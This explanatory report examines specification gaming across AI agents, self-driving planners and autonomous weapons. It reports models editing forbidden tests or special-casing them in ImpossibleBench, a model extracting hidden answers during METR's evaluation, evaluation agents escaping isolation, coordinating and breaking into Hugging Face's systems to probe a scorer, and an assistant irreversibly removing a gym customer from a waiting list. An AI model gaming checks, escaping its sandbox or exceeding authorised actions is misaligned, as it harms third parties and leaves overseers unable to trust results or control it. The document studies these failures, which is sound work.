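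GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks that involved repairing real software projects. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks that were short programming puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 each passed about half of the conflicting repair tasks.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which their instructions explicitly forbade. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised a particular test, code that gave different answers on successive calls, and code that redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. These three methods comply with "do not modify the tests" and break only the broader instruction against tailoring the code to the tests. A user who had written only the narrow prohibition would therefore have got a useless program even though the model had followed the instruction literally.

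Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | o3 | Short puzzles | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | GPT-5 | Repairs | 54% | 9% |
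| Option to flag the task for a human | o3 | Repairs | 49% | 12% |

The loosest wording asked the model to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that chose the tests may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. That could explain GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 percent on the puzzles, but not its 54 percent on the repairs, where the strict instructions made the priority clear. The repairs involved larger programs and more tools, and the comparison does not show which difference weakened the instruction.

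Hiding the tests reduced violations almost to zero but also made the agents worse at solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them without reducing their honest performance, but left the other three methods open.

Zhang gave seven repair tasks with conflicting requirements from ImpossibleBench to three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One group of agents received only the task. A second group also read that another agent had edited the protected tests without penalty, and a third read that such an edit had been reversed as a violation. A fourth group received a false message that someone in authority had approved the edit.

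Agents working alone edited a protected test in three of 202 valid runs, all among the 52 runs with the false approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in two of seven such runs when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none with more cumbersome tools. Gemini did it once and restored the test on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 made no such edits in 81 runs, but the wording of its instructions still affected how its runs ended. It nearly always reported the problem to a human under Zhang's own strict instructions, but often just stopped under instructions that said "STOP".

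These results look much better than those from ImpossibleBench, but Zhang's agents faced less temptation. They learned at the start that the tests were contradictory and that editing them was out of scope, and they could stop or call for a human at any point. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, so the count would miss an agent that tailored its code to them. With only seven tasks, even zero edits in 81 runs is compatible with a true rate of a few percent.

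It is also debatable whether acting on the false approval was disobedience. Zhang treats it as a failure because a message in the conversation should not override the standing rule. But the message appeared where a user's real permission normally would. If the agent believed the message, it was mistaken about its limits, which is a different fault from disregarding them.

### How gaming distorts measurement

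Gaming also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counted any use of bugs in the test environment, and any strategy that the task disallowed, as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

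| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three describe the same runs. Scoring an attempt as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, when it may only have taken a shortcut. Scoring it as a success credits the model with skills the shortcut may not have required. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

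METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other scores that OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model's software skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this openness suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model appears to cheat much less, evaluators will have to establish whether it is cheating less or has learned to avoid detection.

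### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

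OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

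OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to exchange messages, gained internet access and eventually entered Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it.

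The apparent motive was to pass the evaluation. Within hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flags without exploiting the programs. They had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would reject such flags. Much of their later work went into finding ways to mislead the scorer. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR concludes that the attackers' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, Redwood, 2026) reports that this aim was the most common reason given in the agents' written reasoning.

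OpenAI's actual scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The early shortcut would have earned a pass, so it was a clear case of specification gaming. The break-in could not have improved anyone's score. The agents were trying to game a specification that they had inferred wrongly.

The agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that many had recognised the limit. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might lead to a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. This resembles the false approval in Zhang's experiment, except that here the message came from another agent, which had no authority to approve the action. Some agents called the activity unethical and left.

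Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly disclosed its involvement two days later. OpenAI quarantined the internal research model responsible for most of the activity and delayed its largest training runs. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments, required automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of them, and expanded training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken.

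The outside investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts also contained results that the agents had falsified, although every falsification the investigators noticed was a small-scale test.

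### The gym booking

A report from Australia a few weeks later involved a more ordinary task. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber-security agency, relayed an ABC News story about a man who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes (ASD, 2026). The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The man had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. ASD links the case to specification gaming.

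Accounts differ on what the man asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the assistant to move him up the list. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes a version in which the man was fourth and asked only whether he could move to the top. The assistant then replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place.

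The case is gaming if the man gave an instruction, because the assistant carried it out by a means he would probably have ruled out. If he asked a question, the assistant took an irreversible action to find the answer, which looks more like a misreading of how much he had authorised. Removing one person would also have moved him only to third place, so the assistant would not have achieved what he had asked about.

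### Unstated limits or unreliable compliance

These cases can be read as failures by the builders, who left limits unstated or didn't enforce them. The gym case fits this reading well because the booking system let any customer cancel someone else's place. The sales test fits it equally well because firm rules almost eliminated the violations. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the conditions that make unsafe actions more likely.

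OpenAI's own account also supports this reading. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. During an earlier training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

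OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers. When it later ran the same kind of evaluation with the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both assessments in hindsight, and the first changed the instructions and the software together, so the effect of the instructions alone can't be determined from it.

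Blaming the builders is less convincing when they both stated a limit and tried to enforce it. Zhong and colleagues had refined their instructions to prevent cheating, and GPT-5 still cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting repairs. OpenAI had tested its agents' isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. If every successful escape counts as proof of poor enforcement, because the builders should have found the flaw, then no evidence could count against blaming them.

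A competing interpretation is that such systems do not reliably obey stated limits, however clearly people write them. The results on the impossible repair tasks support this, as do the agents that described the Hugging Face attack as unauthorised and joined it anyway. However, the evidence does not show that prohibitions are useless. GPT-5 broke strict instructions on the repair tasks but almost always followed them on puzzles, and Claude Fable 5.1 never edited a protected test in Zhang's experiment.

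A written prohibition leaves the forbidden action available but makes the model less likely to take it, by an amount that depends on the model, the task and the wording. It therefore differs from both a hard constraint, which rules the action out, and a soft constraint with a known penalty. A developer who measures the effect of a prohibition on one kind of task cannot assume it will be the same on another.

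The strongest evidence of unreliable compliance also comes from tasks that models can't complete without breaking the rules, but even there the builders' choices affect how often models break them. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 had instructions to stop if it found a faulty test, but the software kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. Giving the model a working way to stop cut its violation rate on the repair tasks from 54 to 9 percent. The same option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

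## Driving objectives, traffic rules and the road record

Developers must test a language model to find out how much a written prohibition restrains it. But engineers of self-driving vehicles write many of the vehicles' goals and limits as formulas, so they can often calculate, without testing, how a plan would score and which risks would raise that score.

### How a planner scores a path

The planner is the part of the software that chooses where to drive. Many planners generate candidate paths a few seconds long, predict what would happen on each, and pick the one with the best score. Progress and a smooth ride raise the score, while passing too close to other road users or breaking a traffic rule lowers it.

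NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, uses a score of this kind. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, describe how it rates a four-second plan:

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. N is 0 if the vehicle causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. D is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. P stands for progress, T for time-to-collision (whether the vehicle stays a few moments away from hitting something) and C for comfort.

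A zero for N or D acts as a hard constraint, while the other three terms can be traded against each other. Full comfort counts as much as 0.4 of progress, so an optimiser will give up all comfort for any larger gain in progress.

A planner trained only to imitate recorded human driving has no reward. In reinforcement learning, engineers use a score such as NAVSIM's as the reward during training, and the finished network proposes a path directly. Other systems learn to predict the score and use the prediction to choose between candidate paths while driving. Engineers can also train a model to provide the reward, for example from people's ratings of different paths.

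### A price for crashing

Suppose an engineer gives a vehicle 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 points per collision. A vehicle that crashes once every 200 kilometres earns 200 points and loses 100 over that distance, for a net score of 100, while a parked vehicle scores 0. Driving and staying parked score the same at one crash per 100 kilometres, and driving scores better at any lower crash rate.

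Phil Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* uses a rough US average of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or about 161 million kilometres. Most collisions kill nobody, so this rate and the break-even rate measure different things. But even if only one in 1,000 human collisions were fatal, people would drive about 161,000 kilometres between collisions, 1,600 times the break-even distance.

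A vehicle trained on this reward would still gain from avoiding a crash, but it would accept too much risk in exchange for progress. Driving for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 50 earns it 10 extra points, which offsets a 10 percent higher chance of a collision in that hour.

### Knox and colleagues' eight checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, similarly examined published rewards. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers, and applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

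| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 clearly had shaping, 2 arguably |
| Preference order | A worse trip that scores higher | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
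| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward ignores | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards adjusted until the agent drives acceptably | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task or reward | 9 of 10 |

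The preference check compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a vehicle that never leaves its parking space. The invented reward passes the check on a 10-kilometre trip, where the crash scores 5 − 100 = −95 and parking scores 0. It fails on a 300-kilometre trip, where the vehicle earns 150 points before crashing and so scores 150 − 100 = 50, more than parking. Knox and colleagues could evaluate nine published rewards, and seven of them failed the check.

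The indifference check asks how often a trip must succeed before driving scores as well as parking. On the 10-kilometre trip, a success scores 10 and a crash −95. If p is the chance of success, the two options tie when

$$10p - 95(1-p) = 0.$$

This gives 9.5 successful trips per crash. Adding the half-trip that ends in the crash makes 10 trips, or 100 kilometres, which matches the earlier figure.

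None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated that standard by multiplying the police-reported crash rate for this age group by 37. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving still scored better than parking for a vehicle that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or 74,000 times as often as the age group as a whole. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards should not apply to it.)

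Small collision penalties have a practical use early in training. If the penalty is too large, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn that it scores better by staying still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty to its proper level as the driving improves.

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. It can speed up learning, but it also changes the agent's objective. One published reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably. Researchers on a racing project reported that their car took worse lines because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track. Knox and colleagues noted no other loopholes.

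Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had adjusted the rewards until any obvious loopholes disappeared. The survey is therefore strong evidence that researchers wrote faulty rewards, but much weaker evidence that agents exploited them. Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward adjusted by trial and error may fail in untested conditions, such as longer training.

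Even progress is hard to score. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 50 percent progress, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second.

One remedy they explore is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 and a fatal crash cost only $11.6 million, driving would break even at one fatal crash per 11.6 million kilometres, about 14 times the human rate in Koopman's figure. A defensible price for a death would therefore not be enough to require a vehicle to be as safe as a human driver. A regulator that wanted that level of safety would have to set it as a separate limit.

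### Planners trained on a benchmark score

NAVSIM's score passes the preference check because a vehicle that stands still on a clear road scores higher than one that crashes. The stationary vehicle gets full marks for time-to-collision and comfort and none for progress, for a total of 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that hits a static object can score at most 0.5, and one that causes a collision with another road user scores 0.

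The indifference check gives a worse result. If a manoeuvre scores 1 when it works and 0 when it ends in a crash, its average score is higher than the score for standing still as long as the chance of a crash within a single four-second plan is below 5/12, or about 42 percent. A planner will usually have a safer way to move, so this threshold does not predict how often it will crash. But researchers have used the score as a training reward, including for ReCogDrive and NoRD, two of the planners that Zhu and colleagues tested.

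Zhu and colleagues tested whether a higher score means better driving. The score gives no weight to driving in the right direction, so they built 42 pairs of paths that were almost identical in everything that does affect the score. One path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score between the two paths was 0.00002.

Zhu and colleagues then compared published planners before and after optimisation. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the smaller ReCogDrive planner from 0.863 to 0.905, but its score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Its planned paths also became much less steady, with a measure of changes in heading rising from 0.50 to 1.69 radians. Unsteadiness has little effect on the overall score because a simulated controller smooths the path before NAVSIM scores it. When they removed about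 70 percent of this unsteadiness from another planner's paths, the average score changed by less than 0.01.

NoRD, by contrast, improved on nearly every measure. Its score rose from 0.738 to 0.846, it drove in the right direction more often, and its paths became steadier. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room for real improvement, as in the early stage of the speed-and-care example.

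In another test, on 288 scenes, Zhu and colleagues changed how the simulator carried out the plans. In one version a simulated controller steered the car along the planned path, and in the other the car moved exactly as planned. The planner chose a new path every half second.

| Planner | Score with controller, before and after optimisation | Score with exact movement, before and after optimisation |
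|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Training improved the first three planners' results when they were tested with the controller but worsened them when they were tested without it. After training with the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes when tested with it, down from 66, but in 111 scenes when tested with exact movement instead, up from 26. The planners may have been exploiting a controller that hid their faults, although Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the cause. The scenes came from a set chosen because another planner had failed on similar ones, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary roads.

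*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated traffic. An early version of the model scored well on a measure of speed control by making most of the vehicles it steered stall, much as one parked car raised the average speed in the merging simulation. In response, the researchers also reported how many vehicles had stalled and how many had left the road.

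*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent specification gaming by changing a benchmark's scoring before using it for training. The benchmark compares a planned path with up to three paths that people have graded. It checks the vehicle's position only at three and five seconds, so a planner could stray in between. It also counts only the best match, so a planner could learn to copy whichever highly graded path is easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and combined all the graded paths, weighting them only by grade.

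Designers now look for such exploits and repair their scores. A newer version of NAVSIM's score gives no credit to a plan that breaks the rule on driving direction. TOAD, which searches for high-scoring paths while driving, drove in the right direction slightly more often when it used that version. However, scores can still reward large risks, and several of the planners Zhu and colleagues tested got worse at things the score did not measure.

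### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* ranks rules by importance instead of setting a penalty for each violation. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and a later paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), compare two paths by the most important rule each one breaks. The path is better if that rule ranks lower than the other path's. If the two rules rank equally, the path with the smaller violation is better.

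Suppose a van is blocking the street ahead of an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle's rules, in order of priority, are to keep a metre from pedestrians, stay on the correct side of the road and arrive on time. Squeezing past on the near side would bring it within 90 centimetres of a pedestrian, which breaks the first rule. Crossing the centre line breaks only the second rule, and waiting breaks only the third. Under this rulebook, waiting is the best choice, followed by crossing the line and then squeezing past, however long the delay. With a weighted sum, a long enough delay could make squeezing past the best choice.

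Because the ranking is strict, the vehicle waits behind the van even if no traffic is coming and the van's driver has left for the day. If the designer ranks punctuality above the rule against crossing the centre line, the vehicle will cross the line to save a second. A ranking alone cannot express "cross if the delay is long and the road is clear", so the designer has to write a more detailed rule.

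*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) shows a planner choosing which rules to break in simulation. Its highest-ranked rule is to stay out of a 10-by-4-metre zone around every other vehicle. Below that are rules against crossing the solid line on the right and the dashed line on the left, then a rule to stay aligned with the lane, then minimum and maximum speeds. In one scene the planner crossed the dashed line. In another it crossed the solid line and overtook a car from the shoulder. In a third it stopped, because keeping to the minimum speed ranked below staying in its lane. Each choice followed the ranking, so if a city didn't want vehicles overtaking on the shoulder, engineers would have to change the ranking or add a rule.

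### Safe distances and responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead defines when a vehicle is in danger and how it must respond. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

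For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \Big[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big]_+ .$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for $\rho$ seconds before it responds, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

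Both cars in this example travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car has a response time of 1 second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the actual gap is shorter, the rear car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this procedure will never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold.

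The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the engineer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 48.2 metres, which is too short if the car then brakes at 8 m/s². If the engineer allows for the front car braking however hard, the gap becomes 81.5 metres, and the vehicle treats every car ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that road conditions vary so much that guaranteeing safety is hard without restricting the vehicle too much.

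As with other constraints, a planner that gains from following closely will tend to settle at the minimum gap, leaving no extra distance if the assumed braking is wrong. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the proof guarantees that the vehicle itself acts responsibly, but also assumes that the surrounding vehicles do.

### Crashes without blame

A vehicle can meet a limit that covers only at-fault crashes and still have many crashes. In *REFINE* (2022), a method for planning safe paths, a vehicle is not at fault if it has stopped or never hits anything while moving. A vehicle that stops abruptly on a motorway meets this definition even if a lorry runs into it. The paper mentions a stricter version, which would require leaving surrounding vehicles enough time to stop, but uses the simpler one.

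Koopman describes a driverless taxi that human drivers keep hitting from behind because it brakes harder or less predictably than they expect. It could have twice as many crashes as a human-driven taxi without being to blame for any, but its passengers would be no less injured. He also describes a real crash in which a driverless taxi turned across the path of a speeding car, and the company said the other driver was mostly at fault.

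Under RSS, the front car may not brake harder than $b_{\max}$ in a dangerous situation. It may brake up to that limit even when braking is unnecessary, and the car behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. NAVSIM's collision term likewise counts only collisions that are the vehicle's fault, so that term does not penalize a planner trained on it when another car hits it from behind.

In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, denies that RSS is designed to protect manufacturers from liability. He writes that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". Under RSS, a vehicle with a green light may not hit a car blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Shashua challenges critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame against common sense. Mobileye had compared RSS with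 37 types of crash in a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and found no such case.

The duty to avoid accidents answers part of the criticism, because a vehicle that followed RSS could not let a careless driver hit it when it had a safe way out. This duty does not solve the problem of Koopman's robotaxi, which makes the road more dangerous even if everyone agrees that the drivers behind are at fault. The duty to take evasive action begins only when a situation is already dangerous and another driver has failed to respond properly, so it does not require the vehicle to drive in a way that people can anticipate. Koopman proposes measuring both total harm and blame, which would show whether robotaxis reduce crashes or shift the blame for them to human drivers.

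### Incidents on public roads

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona (The Drive, *Intel Responds to Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*). The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

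That was misperception, and nothing suggests that the planner scored better by failing to recognise her. Human decisions made the error more dangerous. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, and relied on a safety driver to take over. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for such systems, Uber did not monitor whether the driver was paying attention and underestimated how easily people relax when they trust automation. It also argues that a faster warning would have given the driver more time.

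In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose software let them roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no other road users nearby. This broke traffic law, but it was not specification gaming, because Tesla's engineers had written the function deliberately and the cars did what it specified.

The school-bus cases involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, are harder to classify. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

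NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off again too early. It adds that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles. According to the rest of the explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could determine while yielding that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". A rule meant partly to help school buses could therefore lead the vehicle to pass one.

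The rule requiring the vehicle to wait conflicted with the rule requiring it to keep out of the way. Ranking the first rule higher would have resolved the conflict, provided the vehicle recognised the bus's signals. Waymo updated the software across its fleet in November 2025 and filed the recall the next month.

Another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, for a different reason. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the investigators' preliminary findings. The vehicle stopped, and its software sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software relied on the assistant as it would on a sensor, and the assistant misperceived the scene, so a better ranking of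 the rules would not have prevented the error.

NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the software update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The January case shows why the number of violations alone is not enough to determine whether the original fault remains.

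Also in January, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 miles an hour struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Land Line, she ran out between two vehicles in a queue, the Waymo braked, and she reported minor injuries. The preliminary findings do not establish whether 17 miles an hour was slow enough beside vehicles that could hide a child, which is the main question for a planner. The RSS rule on limited visibility covers this situation.

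The three-question test gives these results:

| Incident | Specification met? | Intended outcome missed? | System's own search? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | No | Yes | No evidence | Misperception, made worse by human settings |
| Tesla rolling stops, 2022 recall | Yes | Not for Tesla | No | Human setting |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 recall | One rule met, another broken | Yes | Unknown | Conflicting rules, possibly gaming |
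| Waymo school bus, 12 January 2026 | Only on the false answer | Yes | No | Misperception by a remote assistant |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unclear |

None of these incidents is an established case of specification gaming. The first Waymo fault comes closest, but the public account fits two explanations. Engineers may have written an explicit instruction to move whenever the vehicle was blocking a bus, without considering a bus that had stopped to let children off, which would be a human error in the rules. Or the planner may have driven on because the penalty for blocking the bus outweighed the penalty for passing it. This would be specification gaming, made possible because the penalty for passing was set too low. Investigators would need the scores the software gave to waiting and driving on when it moved off to tell which explanation is correct.

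## Autonomous weapons: mission goals, firing limits and the evidence

Waymo's records could show whether its planner drove past school buses because doing so scored better. The same question is harder to answer about weapons because armed forces rarely publish the instructions they give their software. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition, and Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) calls the ICRC's version perhaps the closest thing to a standard one.

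### From an order to a specification

An order usually passes through many people before anyone fires. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a newsletter essay by benvanroo, summarises the cycle that US doctrine lays down. It begins with the commander's objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets, match weapons to them, assign forces to the attack, and assess the results afterwards. Somebody at any of these steps can ask what the attack is meant to achieve, but a weapon acting alone has only what people programmed into it.

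Suppose a commander wants transport aircraft to cross a valley safely this afternoon, and sends an uncrewed aircraft to disable the radars there within two hours. The order might become this specification:

| Part | What the system receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The number of radars hit | Whether the transports can cross safely |
| Target type | Signals that match a stored list of radars | How much each radar matters |
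| Area | A square 20 kilometres on a side | Radars outside it that also cover the valley |
| Time window | Two hours | How long the effect has to last |
| Protected sites | No strike within 500 metres of a listed site | Sites that nobody listed |
| Harm limit | A maximum estimate of civilian casualties per strike | Errors in the estimate |
| Rules of engagement | Fire only at a radar that is tracking the aircraft | How the aircraft came to be tracked |

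*Rules of engagement* are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. Each entry in the middle column is a sensible translation of something the commander wants, and a staff officer reading them one at a time would probably approve them all.

### Fixed signatures and planned attacks

Many autonomous weapons already in service match what they sense to a fixed signature. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, then dives at the source. The Phalanx gun on many warships fires at objects whose speed and course fit an incoming missile. These weapons can hit the wrong thing, but they have little opportunity to game a specification because they do not compare thousands of plans to find the one with the highest score.

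A weapon that plans its own course of action would receive the mission and decide for itself where to fly, which targets to attack first and when to fire. Public sources from 2025 and 2026 show militaries using parts of such a system. *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* (Albergotti, 2025) describes drones that a person flies remotely until a target is identified, then switches to autonomous mode so that jamming cannot stop the attack. Albergotti considers the step from there to a drone that finds the target on its own mainly a software challenge.

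Other software helps people choose targets. The US military used language models to identify and rank targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, according to *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. The post argues that the military has adopted these models far faster than anyone can test them for real conditions. The models were part of a targeting system called Maven. Military personnel use Maven to plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

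Claims about full autonomy are harder to assess. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that the ICRC sees autonomous weapons used more and more in combat. Neither report distinguishes weapons that match signatures from weapons that plan. Anthropic, whose models the US military uses, stated in early 2026 that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* contrasts such weapons with Waymo's cars, which still work only in carefully mapped places despite years of driving data and supervised testing.

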